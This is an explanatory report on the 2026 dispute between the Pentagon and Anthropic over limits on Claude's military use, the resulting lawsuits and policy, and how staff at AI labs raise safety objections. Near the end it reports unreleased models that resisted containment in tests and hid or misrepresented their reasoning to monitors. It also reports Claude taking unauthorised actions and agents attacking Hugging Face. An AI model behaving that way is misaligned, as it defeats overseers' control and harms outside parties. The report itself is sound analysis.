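When models are replaced often, an analyst who has learned that one confuses two Iranian units has to find out whether its successor does too, and evaluators have to repeat their tests. The independent test office might have helped, but it has lost much of its staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Since Anthropic can't read the prompts, it learns of a failure only if the government reports it.

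The rules for choosing targets may also have changed. The Pentagon has not published the targeting doctrine it reportedly approved in April, so Bloomberg's account of a larger role for AI is hard to check. That could mean only that AI drafts the target folders analysts used to write. The most important question is whether the new edition kept the 2018 ban on letting a "mechanistic or numeric process" settle a strike that could kill civilians. If it did, an officer who objected to an automated recommendation could cite that ban.

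### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. That month he told SpaceX employees that he wanted systems "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

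Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Its terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

The company gave a different reason for each. It considered Claude still too unreliable for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do, though a better model might resolve that objection. On surveillance, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency that lawfully bought location data might use a model to combine it with other records on millions of people. "Any lawful use" would allow this unless a specific law forbade it.

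Amodei exchanged emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. They traded draft wording, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

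If the company refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

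### The ban and the memo behind it

President Donald Trump announced on social media on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The military was still using Claude when the war on Iran began the next day.

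Michael completed a four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and accused it of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call it for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

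Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute, made the assessment instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office this responsibility for AI, but nobody had amended the regulation. An official with no part in the negotiations might have reached the same conclusion, or asked why the Pentagon had found no such risk in two years of using Claude under the same limits. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

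### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | Section 3252 of Title 10, aimed at sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation | The second designation |
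| First response | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Declined on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on a contract term is not the covert sabotage that Section 3252 addresses. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin made her earlier order permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Her order doesn't require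 the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon's doubts more weight. In April they refused to suspend the designation, unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In September Katsas wrote, with Rao's agreement, that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

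Differences between the two laws explain only part of the conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. Lin, however, found two constitutional violations in measures from the same dispute.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. It appears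 not to have ruled by early December either. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check several contracts before using a single system. The rules could also change whenever a supplier revised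 its policies or came under new ownership.

The argument about reliability has some basis. A company that feels strongly about how the military uses its product might train a later version to be less helpful with some tasks, and tests could miss this because evaluators can try only a small share of the possible prompts. David Parnas made a similar point about missile-defence software. Lawfare acknowledged that Claude posed "vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view, though it thought the designation had serious legal problems. The argument is weaker as a case against Anthropic in particular, because any supplier could tamper with a model in this way, including one that had accepted all the Pentagon's terms.

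Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. A helicopter maker can refuse to certify its aircraft for storms without claiming authority over military operations, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael countered that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, so Anthropic's refusal to sell for two purposes gave it little power to block them.

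That reply depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace Claude. If several comparable models are available on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal barely limits the military. If only one model can do a job, its maker's terms effectively become military policy, which is what Thayer fears. Between these extremes, the democratic argument is strong on the question of who should decide what the military may do. It doesn't justify punishing a supplier for refusing, and Thayer himself agreed with Lin that invoking national security can't exempt a decision from court review.

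It also assumes that elected officials have set adequate limits, though the Pentagon's directive does not ban any autonomous weapon outright. Hegseth assured senators that a human was in the loop, but he had refused a contract term that would have prevented Claude from replacing that human. He may have wanted to leave the choice to future commanders, which is defensible, but it means his assurance was not binding.

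Congress may narrow which military uses of AI count as lawful. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require AI systems used in targeting to let operators stop them and to record the data and logic behind their selections. It would also forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. On domestic surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other refusal, the draft is less specific than several Democratic proposals. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

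### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that it published allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. If a new Pentagon directive required less human control, the contract would too.

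Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that evening, though OpenAI had just taken his company's customer. OpenAI could answer that its approach lets public officials set the rules and still gives the company a clause to cite if officials break them.

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. The full contracts are not public. Hegseth's January order implies that all eight companies accepted "any lawful use", but some may have negotiated qualifications like OpenAI's.

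### The contract clauses in NSPM-11

The White House turned the dispute into general policy in NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor.

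Agencies could already end most contracts "for convenience", meaning without showing that the supplier had done anything wrong. The memorandum instructs them to use that power, as far as the law permits. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year for needs such as testing or urgent operations, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and notes that many people consider it a response to Anthropic. But the clause itself never uses the phrase "any lawful use", and a usage policy that a company can't enforce technically doesn't obviously let it "prevent use" of anything. A government lawyer could argue that a right to sue or cancel the contract does. A single refusal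 may also not count as a repeated pattern. Suppliers have to guess how an agency will interpret the clause, so their safest choice is not to ask for limits.

The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal points out that the memorandum creates no dedicated body to enforce its civil liberties provisions. The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era one that had required several layers of review before an agency deployed AI.

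### Doubts inside the government

No serving official appears to have publicly opposed the measures against Anthropic. Retired officers, former service secretaries and former senior national security officials did, in briefs filed in support of the company in March. They had less to lose, and their views may or may not resemble those of people still serving.

The agencies' internal messages, which the government had to give the court, mostly show haste. On Friday 27 February, the government's central purchasing agency suspended all Anthropic models, and the personnel office blocked Claude. Someone at the State Department wrote "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only steps that fell short of a final decision. Veterans Affairs, for instance, suspended access "until further guidance". That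 could be quiet resistance, but ordinary caution about a social media post would explain it equally well.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is the most interesting exception because it belongs to the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using a Mythos model that month, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same. Anthropic engineers with security clearances have worked inside the NSA, according to Small Wars Journal. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), drawing on Breaking Defense, reports that an exception allowed the NSA to keep the model after NSPM-11.

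The NSA's conduct undercut the official position more than any brief did, and Lin noted that the government never explained that conduct. But it isn't clear that anyone at the NSA was dissenting. Its staff may have agreed with Hegseth about Anthropic and still wanted the best tool for finding software flaws. Either way, the NSA's need for the tool protected its access better than an argument about fairness probably would have.

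Much less is public about the CIA. NSPM-11 applies to it, and makes the director of national intelligence responsible for ending offending contracts for intelligence agencies' systems. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, questioned the reliability of language models in 2024, saying people should treat one like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have a good idea but also makes things up. He still wanted analysts to use the models, with this in mind. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their errors are still harder to notice in intelligence work than a weapon missing its target, because a false sentence in an assessment may look like all the others.

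Under Secretary Michael's own memo contains the most sweeping official criticism of the models' reliability. He warned of hidden biases, performance that degrades over time and a "black box" that the Pentagon would have to trust. He directed this at Anthropic, but most of it applies equally to the replacements, so an officer who wanted more testing of an OpenAI or Google model could cite the memo.

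### A contract term as a channel

People outside an institution can raise objections within it through a vendor's terms of use. These terms do well on the first of the four questions for judging a channel, which is whether the objection reaches the person who decides. Amodei emailed an under secretary for three months and then met the defense secretary. Few analysts or military lawyers have had such access. But Amodei had it as the company's chief executive, and an Anthropic engineer with a doubt would have had to persuade him first.

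Anthropic objected early enough to defend its general limits on Claude, since the Pentagon had not yet used the model for either forbidden purpose, as far as anyone has shown. But once a model is on a classified network, the company can't see what people ask it to do, so it can't object to a particular doubtful strike or search in time to stop it.

A contract, unlike advice, can bind the government, but someone has to notice a breach. With Claude Gov, that would have to be someone inside the government, such as a Pentagon lawyer who learned that an office was using the model to direct drones without an operator. The lawyer could have cited a written prohibition, which is more definite than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". A contract that allows "any lawful use" removes that prohibition, so the lawyer would have to argue about what the law requires.

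Contract terms are weakest on the last question, because the customer can refuse them. Hegseth removed them from future contracts with one order, and eight companies signed agreements within four months. Anthropic kept its two limits but told the court that, if the measures took full effect, it could lose half or more of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. Other suppliers have reason to be careful even after Lin's ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

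## Objectors inside the AI companies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer could do with a finished model. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have been arguing about earlier decisions: whether to train a more capable model at all, use it inside the company, or release it. They face some of the same obstacles as officers and analysts, but they can quit whenever they like, and some of the executives they want to persuade say they have the same fears.

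### What each channel can stop

Before releasing a frontier model, a company usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that it deceives people. Safety staff compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards each level of danger requires. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. The group is more like a military lawyer advising on a strike than an under secretary in the Pentagon's senior review, who can block a weapon alone.

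| Channel | What it can stop | Who can weaken or abolish it |
|---|---|---|
| Release review | A release, if executives take the advice | The executives |
| Safety framework | Training or release, while the rule stands | The company, by rewriting it |
| Board of directors | A release, or the chief executive's career | Whoever appoints the directors |
| Outside testers | Nothing directly, though they can warn the company and sometimes the public | The company, by ending their access |
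| Whistleblower law | Retaliation against the person who reports | Legislatures |

Under an unusually strict framework, Anthropic once pledged to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pledge written before anyone understood the risks could force a pointless halt while rivals carried on. But the change also removed a fixed rule that a researcher could cite to argue for stopping a training run. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

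California's 2025 law SB 53 makes frameworks somewhat harder to ignore. Large developers must publish one, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They can still rewrite it, much as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fortune (2025) reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. They had far more power than any group of officers or analysts in the military cases, and they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to check the chief executive. The directors had explained their decision poorly, so the episode doesn't show that the staff were indifferent to safety. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring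 agreement with Delaware's attorney general gave a safety committee of the nonprofit's board authority to halt a release.

Outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, get access to models on terms the companies set. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get roughly the same access as an employee. This is the closest of all the channels to a military inspector general. But Anthropic can ask the evaluators it invited to leave, whereas a defense secretary cannot abolish an inspector general's office that Congress created. Amodei wants legislation to make such evaluators compulsory.

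### Whistleblower law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has also barred frontier developers in California from punishing some employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The protection also covers reports of breaches of the act. The largest companies must provide an anonymous internal route for reports, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer who reported the Baghuz strike, had no comparable guarantee of an answer.

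But the protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably excludes a researcher who just trains models. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or a superior, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Neither law is designed to protect employees who post their concerns on social media.

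The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader in one respect, because it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or if those people have reason to believe the danger is imminent. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. It is uncertain how much this would help an employee in San Francisco.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees who report serious dangers from AI even if their company has broken no law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal law already protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, so an employee who thinks it is misleading investors about safety and reports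 it may now be protected under that law.

None of these laws lets an employee stop a training run. Like the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, they mainly deal with what happens to people after they speak up.

### Speaking up and leaving in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Signing carried little risk, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed too. The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

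Jacob Coxon went much further, resigning from Anthropic on 8 September with a post on X. The 27-year-old researcher had worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

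The details in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) are less damning of Anthropic than the post. Coxon, who had been there for four months, told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. But he expected that it would, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so the warning is hard to dismiss as a marketing stunt, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

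Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), responded publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal guess that nobody can test, but the admission that there is no plan comes from the person responsible for the work. There appears to be no report that Anthropic punished him for it.

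David Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he announced that he had resigned after three and a half years and called the company's culture "broken". He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the models' abilities. His example was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several independent safeguards against any one human error, but he doubted that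 new rules alone would achieve this.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Drew Cukor's argument for Project Maven, that software improves through use, is also a serious argument for OpenAI's approach. But an autonomous agent that breaks into another company's computers has already harmed someone outside the test, and Robinson is right that learning by trial and error becomes harder to defend as the errors get bigger.

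Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Albert Hirschman observed that colleagues may discount critics who stay. But if the most worried employees leave first, fewer people remain to object to the next model.

OpenAI has already lost many such people. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling very capable AI, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's head of ethics, its head of safety systems (Johannes Heidecke) and two former leaders of safety work had also left. OpenAI put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, an executive, told WIRED that this would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. An earlier role could avoid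 the problem John Hawley found with Patriot, which was tested too late to change the design. But Glaese, who is responsible for safety objections, also shares responsibility for the research they might delay.

### Doubts about the unreleased models

The most worrying account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which came out on 24 November and relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

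Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these views are among thousands of employees, but the sources describe tests that outsiders can't see.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Neither spokesperson disputed the employees' central claim about the models.

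The companies had already stopped some work. The News International reports that OpenAI cancelled its latest model after testing revealed safety problems, and stopped training its most advanced ones. If so, the case resembles the Sergeant York gun, which the Pentagon dropped after testers found faults. It isn't public whether anyone had to argue for OpenAI's decision. Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. As with Patriot in 2003, the change followed an incident, so it is hard to credit the change to anyone's earlier warning.

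### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted this delay. He also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

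He does not mention staff objections in that passage. The Axios story can't have caused the delay, since Anthropic's spokesperson had already cited delays to pretraining in it, six days before the announcement. Employees may well have pressed for the delay internally before then. It matches part of what the worried employees wanted, and a company in a close race would not choose it to save time. But Amodei had his own reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he had argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to adopt.

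There is no public evidence that staff objections caused the delay, but they probably contributed, if only because Hubinger and others with the same doubts are employed to advise the company. In the military cases, it was usually clear who objected and who decided. This is less clear at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the alignment lead were both saying publicly that development was too fast, so a memo from a worried researcher might have changed nothing or might have determined the date.

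The six-week delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the group's model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

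He expects more from another of Anthropic's steps, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. The forecasters think that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks. These estimates come from modeling something that has never happened, so they are best used as a rough comparison between the two measures. They also don't measure whether the delay achieves its main purpose. Six weeks of security work could keep a thief from copying the model even if the model arrives only three days later.

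Lifland's group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects it to bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Since the company has abandoned its earlier rule for when to stop, employees who think it is time to stop would have to persuade its leaders.

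### How far the military record applies

The largest difference is that AI researchers can quit. They have no duty to obey, commit no crime by refusing a task, and can usually find another well-paid job. This makes a threat to leave credible when it comes from AI staff, especially when many of them make it together, as in 2023. A single resignation puts less pressure on a company. Coxon's reached an enormous audience, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited it when he promised a bill to pause AI development, but other people at Anthropic could take over his work.

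Quitting has also been expensive. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported it. Employees still have a reason to stay quiet until their remaining shares vest, much as service members do until they qualify for a pension.

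Competition makes it harder for an AI company to act on an objection. A Pentagon official who delays a drone may worry about Russia or China, but Anthropic and OpenAI could also lose customers to a competitor within a month. Executives can therefore agree with an objector about the danger and still refuse to stop, on the grounds that a less careful company would take the lead. That reasoning has some merit, since one company's pause does little if the others continue. But every company can make the same argument, however dangerous the next model is, which is why the July signatories asked governments to act.

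The two settings are more alike in their secrecy. Only people inside the companies can see the unreleased models or the tests that alarmed Mills's sources. An employee who leaks those results will usually face dismissal or a lawsuit, not prosecution under the Espionage Act like Daniel Hale, but the threat is still real. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation, and outsiders can't tell whether the three had objected to anything.

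Safety staff also work to deadlines set by a launch, as targeteers work to deadlines set by the start of a campaign, and they report to executives who want to launch. The Pentagon's test director at least reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. The military record may be too hopeful a guide to dissent at AI companies, because Gene Tate and Korsak could eventually turn to a Senate committee with power over the department's budget, while no legislature controls an AI company's budget.

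Some insiders now favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals. It would also prevent customers and independent researchers from examining the model, so the public would depend even more on the employees and on whichever evaluators the company gave access.
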